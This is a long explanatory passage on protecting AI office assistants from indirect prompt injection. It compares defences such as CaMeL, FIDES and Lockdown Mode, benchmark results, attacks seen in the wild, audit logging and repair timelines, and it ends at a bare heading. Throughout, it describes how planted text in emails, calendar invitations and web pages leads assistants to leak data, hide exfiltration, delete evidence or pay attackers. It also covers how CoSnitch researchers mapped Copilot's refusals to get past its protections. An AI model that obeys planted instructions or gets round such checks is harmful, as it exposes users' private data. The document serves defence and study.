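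Meta's example is an email agent. It could give up A by reading mail only from trusted senders, B by running in a test environment with no real mail, or C by sending only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. As with the trifecta, only giving up C suits the purchasing clerk's question about her supplier's prices, and her assistant would also have to stop loading images from outside addresses.

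An agent can also change its properties during a session if the changes happen in the right order. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the firm's files. Planted text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send the files anywhere.

If a job needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. It admits that supervision fits badly with agents that run in the background, and that people may confirm a warning without thinking. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or false statements in its answers.

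### Six designs and one email assistant

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit, but developers can also divide the work so that one part reads a stranger's email and another decides what to do. Researchers from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere describe six ways to do this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025). They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can give reliable safety guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility to keep untrusted text from triggering harmful actions.

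| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow result, such as yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document |
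| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and toolless models | Falsify values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

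Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with an assistant that can access a mailbox and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The model plans two calls from this request alone, first to read today's calendar and then to email John Doe. The software locks the plan before the model sees the calendar.

One of the calendar entries is a stranger's invitation with planted instructions. Even if these fool the model completely, it can't forward the mailbox, because the plan has no such step, or change the recipient, because the address was already in the plan. But the plan left the body of the email blank, and the model fills it in after reading the invitation. The boss might receive a false schedule or a request to approve a payment.

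It is more dangerous to ask the system to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The system plans to read the email, search recent mail and reply. If the sender is an attacker, the reply sends him data even though every step is legitimate. His instructions could also widen the search and have the model hide extra information in invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve the reply.

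### CaMeL and the document for Bob

A fixed plan controls which tools run but not what data passes between them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, presents CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which controls both. CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

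In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model sees only placeholders for the quarantined model's output. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that DeepMind researchers found in this design. If the quarantined model is asked to find an email address, planted text can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will pass that address on without seeing it.

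In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles this request in three stages.

First, the privileged model turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the language Python. It hasn't seen the notes. In simplified form, the program might be:

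`notes = find_notes("last meeting")`

`address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)`

`title = ask_reader("document Bob wanted", notes)`

`file = fetch_file(title)`

`send_email(to=address, attachment=file)`

Next, an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second and third lines, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a title.

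The interpreter also records where every value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities were references that carried a right of access. The address came from the notes, so if outsiders can write in the notes, the address is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow reading notes but require the user's approval before sending an email to an unknown address.

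Suppose an attacker has managed to add text to the notes. Under a policy that checks both the recipient and the recipient's right to read the file, his options are limited:

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing, because the program has no line for it |
| Replaces Bob's address with his own | The interpreter stops and asks the user about an unknown address |
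| Replaces the title with that of the payroll file | The interpreter blocks the email, unless Bob may read the payroll |
| Replaces the title with that of an outdated contract that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document |

The last attempt succeeds because it breaks no rule about who may read what. Whether the second succeeds depends on the user, and if Bob really has changed his address, an honest request will produce the same question as a fraudulent one.

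The design can also protect cloud customers' privacy. The privileged model has to be capable, so it will probably run on a provider's machines, but it receives only the request. Reading notes is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it, and the privileged model's provider would never see the notes.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of such systems use AgentDojo. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). In each attack, the agent works on an ordinary task while one of its tools returns text with planted instructions. A program then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Both results matter because an agent could avoid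 leaks by refusing to do anything.

The DeepMind paper, in a passage Willison quotes, claims that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later supports the security claim. It tested ten defences on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model rewrote each attack over six rounds, given only how often earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models, even with no attack under way.

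The same attacks raised the success rate against PIGuard, an injection classifier, from 0% to 28% with GPT-4o-mini. Progent, which restricts tool calls to those the user's request seems to need, let through 7.7% of attacks with that model and reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE, which tracks the origin of data somewhat as CaMeL does, reduced task completion by a similarly small amount. But Ma and three of the co-authors also designed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

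Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that this family of defences, including CaMeL, loses up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. The main reason is that a model that plans without reading anything can't plan for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", since it doesn't know what is on the list.

Such requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in at most 63.9% where the user named the action. Progent, ROPE and a third system, DRIFT, kept the rate at 11% or below for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by allowing only tools that read data on many open-ended requests, so the agent would often have failed to do the legitimate tasks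 on the list as well. ROPE instead allows a sensitive detail in a tool call only if it can trace that detail back to the user.

### Labels on the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, gives the model more freedom to read. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules on where it may go. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

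Anything the agent produces from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If one source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. The permitted readers are those who may read every source. Say that the clerk, her director and the firm's lawyer may read a contract, while the clerk and the supplier may read an email between them. For a summary of both, the readers are

{clerk, director, lawyer} ∩ {clerk, supplier} = {clerk}

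so the agent may show the summary to the clerk but not send it to the supplier.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call, mainly against two policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text could have influenced it. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. A planted instruction can still make the agent send an email under the second policy, but the contract can't reach anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Some tools have to satisfy both policies and others only one.

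Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context by storing it under a placeholder. The planning model can retrieve the text, but its whole context then becomes untrusted and the model loses access to consequential tools.

A second model can often make this choice unnecessary by reading the text and returning a very short answer. When a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and enter any meeting in the calendar, the planning model needs only a "yes" or "no" on whether there is a request. That answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so the firm's policy may allow it. The second model then extracts the date and time, which go into the calendar without the planning model seeing them, although an attacker could still invent a meeting.

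### Fewer leaks and fewer finished tasks

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. With its policy checks off, FIDES allowed 21, because the model could inspect the untrusted text and sometimes did. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
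|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. That was still 8 percentage points better than an ordinary agent with the same checks, and the advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some of the remaining failures came from the model confusing its placeholders, which better models should do less often.

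Others were deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which FIDES prevents. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on outside data in 5% of the workspace tasks but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. This agrees with the view of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that an email assistant can usually make its plan in advance. It also suggests that the approach will suit some departments much better than others.

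The zero calls for some caution because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. A firm has no such list of where attacks will come from. It might, for example, trust everything its own staff write, including an email that quotes a stranger's message. The researchers also excluded attacks that only altered text without changing what the agent did or breaking confidentiality.

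In its basic form, FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. EchoLeak got data out through an image address in Copilot's answer, so a firm would have to check answers too. Costa and colleagues say this is possible. The guarantee also doesn't cover information that leaks through the agent's choices. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may learn a little about the private data that led to those calls. ZombieAgent exploited a similar leak by spelling out secrets through the choice of web addresses.

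### Somebody has to write the policy

CaMeL and FIDES enforce whatever policy they are given, but somebody has to write that policy and keep it up to date. The DeepMind researchers name this as an important limitation of CaMeL. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds one large cloud provider's permission system hard to figure out, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

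A careful policy can stop attacks with a fairly small loss in completed tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a tool that turns written policies into checks on each tool call. On one part of AgentDojo, the checks stopped every attack tested and reduced the task completion rate by 8.3 percentage points. An older method, which limits the model to the tools it selects as necessary before starting, reduced the rate by 20.8 points and still let 11.8% of attacks through. Repeating the user's request after the outside text barely reduced the completion rate, but about a third of the attacks worked.

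*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a worst-case experiment. Whenever a subordinate agent received text with planted instructions, the researchers replaced its real instructions with the attacker's, so the agent was certain to attempt the attack. Without a policy, 310 of 735 attacks succeeded against a system built on Claude Opus 4.7. A correctly enforced policy blocks everything it forbids, even when an agent is following the attacker's instructions, but the researchers found that their policies also blocked legitimate work.

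*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded under ideal policies, including attacks refined against the defended agent. But an attacker could still influence which of the allowed actions the agent took. If the clerk's assistant may email any approved supplier, planted text might get it to email the wrong one.

Language models can save labour by drafting policies, but the drafts may not suit new tasks. *ActGov* (2026) used a model to develop policies from sample tasks and tested them on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

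| Policy | Tasks completed on AgentDyn |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% |

A firm that reused its purchasing policy in the personnel department could expect results similar to those in the last row. It would have to revise its policies whenever staff got new tools or new kinds of work.

Another difficulty is that labels spread. Once a stranger's email is in the agent's context, everything the agent writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, including any report it saves. If next week's answer draws on that report, it becomes untrusted too. After a few months, much of what the firm's assistant has written could be barred from use in consequential actions, although nearly all of it is harmless. Costa and colleagues mention research on identifying which messages influenced an answer, so that the answer keeps only their labels. That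 would help, but it replaces a fixed rule with an estimate of what influenced the answer.

### Approving what the policy blocks

When a policy blocks an action, the software can ask a person, which recovers much of the lost work. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that this changes how to judge the work lost under systems like FIDES. They consider it unfair to compare FIDES with an unprotected agent, because nobody should let such an agent make payments unsupervised. They would instead compare it with an agent that asks before every consequential action.

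They tested this on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the model about the policies so it can take them into account when planning.

| Agent | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same, but asks only if the labels break a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
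| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels save people work. People are also more likely to read requests when they see fewer of them. Clicking "approve" out of habit is called confirmation fatigue. Willison points out that it affects even experts, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired and jetlagged.

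PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of text instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs and the user vouches for the email, the agent can do all ten after one question. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, the user approves that too. The study measured how often the agent interrupts people. It assumed that they would recognise and stop every attack, so it can't show how often they would approve one by mistake.

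The wording of the question also matters, because an attacker may be able to influence what the person sees, for instance by giving a harmful file an innocent name. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change, but leave the design of such screens to future work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing a draft is fairly easy at a desk but much harder when the assistant reads it aloud over a phone.

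### Keys the model never sees

An agent can use a password or login key without the model seeing it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a credential vault, which stores a firm's keys outside the agent. To use GitHub, for example, the agent's code picks a connection from a list. Software outside the sandbox then adds the key to the request, but only if the request is addressed to the destination on file for that connection.

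The researchers ran 16 checks on 27 September 2026, and the vault passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the key didn't appear in the code, the sandbox's settings or any of the files they searched. They also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none had received the key.

One connection, to a US economic data service, failed because someone had configured it to put the key in the wrong part of the request. No data leaked, but a firm still has to configure each service correctly for it to work.

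This is a small test by employees of Corvic AI, the company that sells the vault. They didn't try planted instructions, redirected requests or a key supplied by an attacker. The last omission matters because in the attacks on Claude Cowork and on the code assistant that Mandiant tested, the attacker used their own key to get the data out. A vault that protects the firm's keys won't stop this unless it also replaces or rejects every other key.

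Kenney and colleagues openly acknowledge the limits of a vault. They scored several threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are their own judgements, but the differences between them are reasonable.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
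| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The vault does little against the third threat. A fooled model can't reveal a key stored there, but it can still use the key through the vault's software. If the key allows deleting files, the model can delete them.

### False answers

None of these controls ensures that an outsider's text is true. Suppose a supplier has raised its prices by 12%, and one of its emails contains an instruction to report that nothing has changed. With CaMeL or FIDES, a second model reads the email and might return "no increase". The software correctly marks this answer as untrusted and shows it to the clerk, who is allowed to see it. She may then renew the contract at the higher price, and no policy on tool calls would cover that decision.

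A stricter policy can keep untrusted values out of certain actions. For example, FIDES could require that a payment amount come from a trusted source. But the clerk asked about the supplier's emails because they contain the latest prices, so a policy that excluded them would leave her without an answer. Showing her the original passage beside the answer would help more, provided that ordinary software, not the model, selects the source.

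### What products use in late 2026

The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from simulated offices. The products described here use simpler parts of the same approach, mostly asking for approval or turning off channels through which data could leave.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is the clearest example. It launched on 13 February 2026, only for organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It began to reach personal accounts in June. The setting is optional. OpenAI intends it for people with unusual security needs, such as executives, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

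In Rule of Two terms, Lockdown Mode lets ChatGPT keep handling untrusted text and private data but removes most of its ways to communicate. It turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads, the Deep Research and Agent modes, and network access for code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing tool. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only copies that OpenAI has stored, so no request reaches an attacker's server. ShadowLeak, in which Deep Research opened an attacker's address, could not have sent data out. But stored pages can be out of date, so a clerk who wants a supplier's current prices may get last month's.

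Lockdown Mode has an exception for connected apps, because many firms can't work without them. A firm's administrators choose which apps staff may use in Lockdown Mode and which actions each app may perform. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) warns that apps can have their own network access and so can let data out. An email app that may search the mailbox but not send messages can't email data out, but if an administrator allows both, text planted in one message can again cause the app to send another outside the firm.

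Coding agents give users similar choices. OpenAI's Codex lets a developer allow network access to a list of approved domains, and labels the setting "Elevated Risk". According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor can call read-only tools without asking, but needs the user's approval for other calls. Claude's rule for web addresses and Salesforce's list of trusted addresses also work outside the model.

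These controls are easier to understand than labels on every piece of data, and a firm can adopt some of them by changing a setting. But they are less precise. Lockdown Mode turns off web access whether or not the conversation contains anything private, and Copilot Chat's rule applies regardless of whether an outsider's text influenced the call. FIDES could allow harmless cases automatically, but only if someone had labelled the data correctly.

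## Who can notice a leak, and who has to repair it?

Researchers carried out nearly all the thefts described so far, on test accounts or with the owner's permission. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but a firm deciding how much to spend on protection also needs to know whether criminals are trying them and whether anyone has lost data. There is good evidence of attempts but very little of losses, partly because so few people could notice a loss.

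### Attempts outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published the results of searching the public web for text aimed at AI systems. Google's archive held two to three billion pages for each month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that both companies found pranks as well as malicious instructions. Some of these instructions tried to steal login keys or delete files, and one contained everything an agent needed to make a PayPal payment. Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects that the people behind them share tools.

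These searches covered public web pages, so they couldn't find an attack like EchoLeak, which arrives in a private mailbox. They also counted instructions without counting victims. Another security company, Zscaler, tried to find out whether the instructions on one website had worked. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes the site, which posed as a source of programming software and told visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. The attacker's account had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. When Zscaler tested 26 models on the page, four paid.

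Criminals can also buy tools for planting instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month, to tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Underhill (2026) reported on this trade in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The calendar tool exploits calendars that show an invitation before the victim accepts it. Other products may not work at all. One PDF, for example, hides its instruction in a part of the file that an assistant might never read.

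An advertisement shows that someone expects buyers, not that the product has stolen anything. Proofpoint writes that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. Its analysts suspect that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people works so well.

### Has anyone lost data?

Two reports that Google's security staff published in September 2026 mostly describe criminals using AI. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that one attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there, which collected thousands of other organisations' login details in under six hours. Google's analysts also found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. They had not yet seen criminals run a fully autonomous attack. The attackers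 were using the AI in these cases, so even a firm with no assistant of its own could have been a victim.

The other report, from Mandiant, comes closer. It describes a criminal group called TeamPCP that stole login keys for AI services and confidential AI data. The group used more than half a dozen methods against AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. Mandiant doesn't tie the prompt injection to any particular theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that the group sells the keys to other criminals.

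Mandiant also investigated a confirmed theft at a software company. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. Once installed, the malware spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole source code. The assistant contributed to the theft, but Mandiant doesn't call this prompt injection, and the attacker already controlled the session.

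A theft from Cline, which makes a coding assistant, is a better candidate. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing key to release an altered version of Cline's software. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that text in a public bug report could take over the AI helper that sorted those reports, and that an attacker could then steal publishing keys. He believes the thief copied his method. If he is right, criminals have already used indirect prompt injection to steal a company's secrets, though they stole a key rather than mail or customer records.

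No provider, victim or investigator mentioned here has confirmed that criminals took a firm's mail or customer records by planting instructions for an AI office assistant. M-Trends 2026, Mandiant's annual review of the break-ins it investigates, likewise says that 2025 was not the year when breaches directly resulted from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

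Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) gives a very different impression. In its survey of 201 senior security staff at American organisations, 83% said they had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past two years. Prompt injection was among the threats that worried them least, but it had one of the highest incident rates. These answers are self-reported, Cognizant sells consulting, and an "incident" could include a failed attempt, so the survey doesn't contradict Mandiant.

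Cognizant also found that organisations whose security function has a dedicated chief reported the most incidents, which it attributes to better detection and reporting. If that is correct, some firms report no incidents because nobody is looking for them.

### What "no known exploitation" is worth

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused CoSnitch, another Copilot flaw, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. How far such statements should reassure a firm depends on how likely it is that somebody would have noticed a theft. Let p be the probability of a theft before anyone has looked, and d the probability that a theft, if it happened, would have come to light. If no one has reported a theft, the probability that one happened is

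p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability of an attack, p, is 10% before considering whether anyone has reported one. Ransomware, which locks a firm's files until the firm pays, is hard to overlook, so the chance that it would come to light, d, might be 95%. The absence of reports then reduces the probability of an attack to about 0.6%. If a theft through an assistant would come to light only 20% of the time, the absence of reports reduces the probability only to about 8%. These inputs are invented, but they show why the absence of reports can be much stronger evidence against one kind of attack than against another.

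For several reasons, d is probably low for assistants. A conventional theft often leaves a malicious program on a laptop or a login from an unfamiliar place, but an attack like EchoLeak leaves neither. The purchasing clerk signs in as usual, and the assistant searches files that she has permission to open, as it is designed to.

Security software may also miss the planted text. When Proofpoint checked one of the criminals' PDFs with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, none of them detected a problem. One calendar invitation in Proofpoint's report also included a command for the assistant to delete the instructions after sending the data.

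The provider is best placed to notice a leak, because in many of these attacks its own computers sent the data out. Microsoft could search its records for requests that passed through Teams to unfamiliar servers, so its statement about EchoLeak deserves more weight than Aim Labs' statement that it knew of no victims. It would deserve even more if Microsoft said which records it searched and how far back they went. Varonis and Cato can't see other customers' traffic, so their statements add little.

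### Which records can a customer get?

The clerk's firm can get some of the evidence itself. Copilot stores a copy of each question and answer in the firm's tenant, where the firm's administrators can search it. Microsoft's audit log records who used Copilot, when, and which files and messages it drew on.

| Record | Who can see it | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mailbox | The firm | The email with the planted instructions | An email that the attacker got the assistant to delete |
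| Stored questions and answers | The firm | An answer containing a strange link or image address | Data that left without appearing in the answer |
| Audit log | The firm | That Copilot opened a payroll file for a question about parental leave | Whether an outsider's text was the reason |
| Web traffic from the clerk's laptop | The firm, if it keeps such records | An unusually long request to Bing | Requests that started on the provider's computers |
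| The provider's server logs | The provider | A request to the attacker's server | Little about the requests themselves, if the provider kept them |

The firm's own records are most useful in combination. A strange email, a file unrelated to the question and a long web request, all within a minute, would be good evidence of a leak, though each alone looks routine. Someone also has to check the records in time, because Microsoft's standard audit log normally keeps them for only 180 days. If a flaw stayed open for eight months, as CoSnitch did after Microsoft learned of it, the records of the earliest leaks would be gone before it was fixed.

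Even the audit log hasn't always been complete. In August 2025, the security specialist Zack Korman reported that Copilot had left a file out of the log if the user asked it not to link to that file. Microsoft fixed this but decided not to notify customers. A similar request in the EchoLeak email hid the email from the clerk. Such a log is reliable only if the software that fetches the files writes each entry, whether or not the model later cites the file.

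A firm that builds its own agent can record far more, including the full context and every tool call. Mandiant's March 2026 report says that security teams often "did not know where to start" with AI. It advises them to ask their developers for records of the order in which an agent uses its tools and the amount of text going into and out of the model. Reading a database and then immediately contacting an outside service is suspicious, and a sudden change in the ratio of input to output may indicate an attack.

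An unusual sequence of actions is the more promising sign of data theft, because a stolen password adds only a few tokens to an answer and would hardly change the token ratio. But a purchasing agent also reads a database and contacts an outsider when it checks stock and then emails a supplier, so the firm has to know what its agents normally do before it can recognise an unusual sequence. Help Net Security, summarising Mandiant's September report, also recommends recording access to sensitive files and outgoing network traffic.

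A firm might want a language model to read all these logs, since no employee has time to, but the logs can contain text from outsiders. In one of Mandiant's tests, a customer's chatbot handled malicious web code safely in conversation. When the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, the chatbot loaded the same code into a browser, which gave the testers access to other parts of the company's cloud. TeamPCP's attacks on AI security scanners exploit the same weakness. A monitoring model should therefore have no tools that could send data out or change anything.

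### How long repairs take

Companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it, so that criminals can't use it. The table gives the dates for six attacks on Copilot and Agentforce. A dash marks a missing date.

| Attack | Reported to the vendor | Repaired | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By June 2025 | June 2025 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | Mid-August 2026 | August 2026 |
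| SearchLeak | – | June 2026, days before publication | 15 June 2026 |
| ChatMate | – | Before Rubrik recorded its demonstration | 30 July 2026 |
| SalesBleed | 1 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Between late July and late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files | Between late July and late August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
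| ReLeak, images through Bing | Between late July and late August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

Microsoft took five months to fully repair EchoLeak, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. Salesforce took 78 days to repair SalesBleed. Microsoft took at least 11 weeks to repair ReLeak's saved-file flaw and at most about eight weeks to repair the sandbox flaw. The exposure lasted longer than these repair times, because each flaw existed for some time before researchers reported it, and a criminal could have found it first.

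CoSnitch took longest, at about eight months. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that Varonis found it by asking Copilot about the reasons it gave whenever it refused a request. The answers gradually revealed how Copilot's protections worked, and the researchers used that knowledge to build a link that made Copilot carry out an attacker's instructions as soon as someone clicked it.

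At first the link exposed only what the victim had told Copilot in conversation. If she had connected Copilot to her mail, files or calendar, the link could expose those too. The researchers also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. Changing the user's password or setting up her device again wouldn't remove those instructions. Firms normally respond to a break-in by resetting passwords, so someone investigating this attack would also need to inspect the assistant's memory.

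Microsoft gave CoSnitch a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers. According to TechRadar, nobody outside the company knows how. The fix may be that Copilot now explains less about its refusals, which would make new flaws harder to find but might leave the old ones in place.

### Repairs that the customer can't see

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so one repair protects every customer at once. When Microsoft repairs Windows, each firm has to install the update itself. Some firms wait until they have tested it, and careless ones may not install it for months. As heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes, customers did not have to do anything about EchoLeak, and Microsoft published its update notice only for transparency. Central repair is an advantage, especially for small firms with no security staff.

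The disadvantage is that a customer can't act sooner than the provider. If the clerk's firm had known about EchoLeak in February 2025, it could have stopped using Copilot until Microsoft fixed the flaw. But Microsoft had a good reason for secrecy, because it couldn't have told its customers without also informing criminals. That reason weakens as the months pass, because the chance that somebody else finds the flaw grows.

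A customer also can't check the repair. Someone who installs a Windows update can compare the program before and after, while a Copilot customer has to rely on the provider or on researchers who try the attack again. Cato found that Copilot could still send data out through Bing after the SearchLeak repair. The public record may also contain very little. Infosecurity Magazine reported in December 2026 that two of ReLeak's three entries in the catalogue of flaws had numbers but no details yet.

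Severity scores are also less useful here. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because the database's score assumed that the victim didn't have to click. With ordinary software, such scores help a firm decide which update to install first. With Copilot, the firm has no update to install. It mainly needs to know when it was exposed and what to search for in its records, and a severity score includes neither of these.

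### Shared responsibility

Cloud contracts usually follow the shared-responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software it runs. The customer looks after its data, its staff's accounts and the settings it controls, so the clerk's firm is responsible if it makes its payroll folder public. The division depends on the service. A firm that rents a bare virtual machine has to maintain the operating system, while a Copilot subscriber does not.

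An AI assistant makes it harder to divide responsibility for a leak, because a single leak can depend on choices by both the provider and the customer. The provider runs the model, and the customer decides which data to give it and which connectors (links to other services, such as a mail account or a customer database) to switch on.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | An example of failure |
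|---|---|---|
| The model and its injection classifier | The provider | Copilot obeyed the EchoLeak email |
| The list of sites that answers may load images from | The provider | Bing passed on SearchLeak's data |
| An agent's default account | The provider sets it, and the customer can replace it | Agents on Vertex AI could read all of a project's stored data |
| File-sharing settings | The customer | An old salary folder stayed open to all staff |
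| Connectors and public forms | The customer, from the provider's menu | An Agentforce agent read enquiries that anyone could submit |
| The text of an incoming email | Neither | A stranger planted instructions in it |

The providers have a reasonable case for leaving much of this to customers. Only the firm knows which of its files are sensitive and whether an agent needs to read mail from strangers. Providers can't promise that a model will never follow planted instructions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have said so publicly. Mandiant's experience suggests that many firms neglect their share. It found business units that set up AI tools without vetting by their IT departments. Leaders at one firm worried about thieves stealing its model, but the firm had no model of its own to steal because its application used an outside provider's. The weaknesses Mandiant found were often design flaws. In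 one case, developers had stored chat histories in the browser's history.

The customers' case is strongest for finished products such as Copilot. Aim Labs knew of no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak, and Microsoft wrongly ruled out ReLeak's route through the code sandbox in its documentation. Vendors also advertise these assistants for searching mail and files together, so it is hardly fair to blame the clerk's firm for using them that way.

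The most sensible rule is that whoever can change a part of the system should answer for its failures. By this rule, Microsoft was responsible for the flaws in Copilot's link filter and sandbox, and a firm is responsible for its own sharing settings. Mandiant divides organisations into those that use a ready-made AI service, those that combine several components into their own system, and those that train models. Firms in the second and third groups have more responsibility than those in the first because they control more of the system, and they also have access to better records.

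The rule doesn't settle who is responsible when a model obeys a stranger's email and misuses a tool that the customer deliberately connected. The provider can't fully prevent the model from obeying the email, and the customer can prevent the misuse only by disconnecting the tool. A contract can at least specify who bears the loss. It can also require the provider to tell customers about a repaired flaw, keep server logs for a stated period, and search them when a customer suspects a theft.

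### What official bodies ask for

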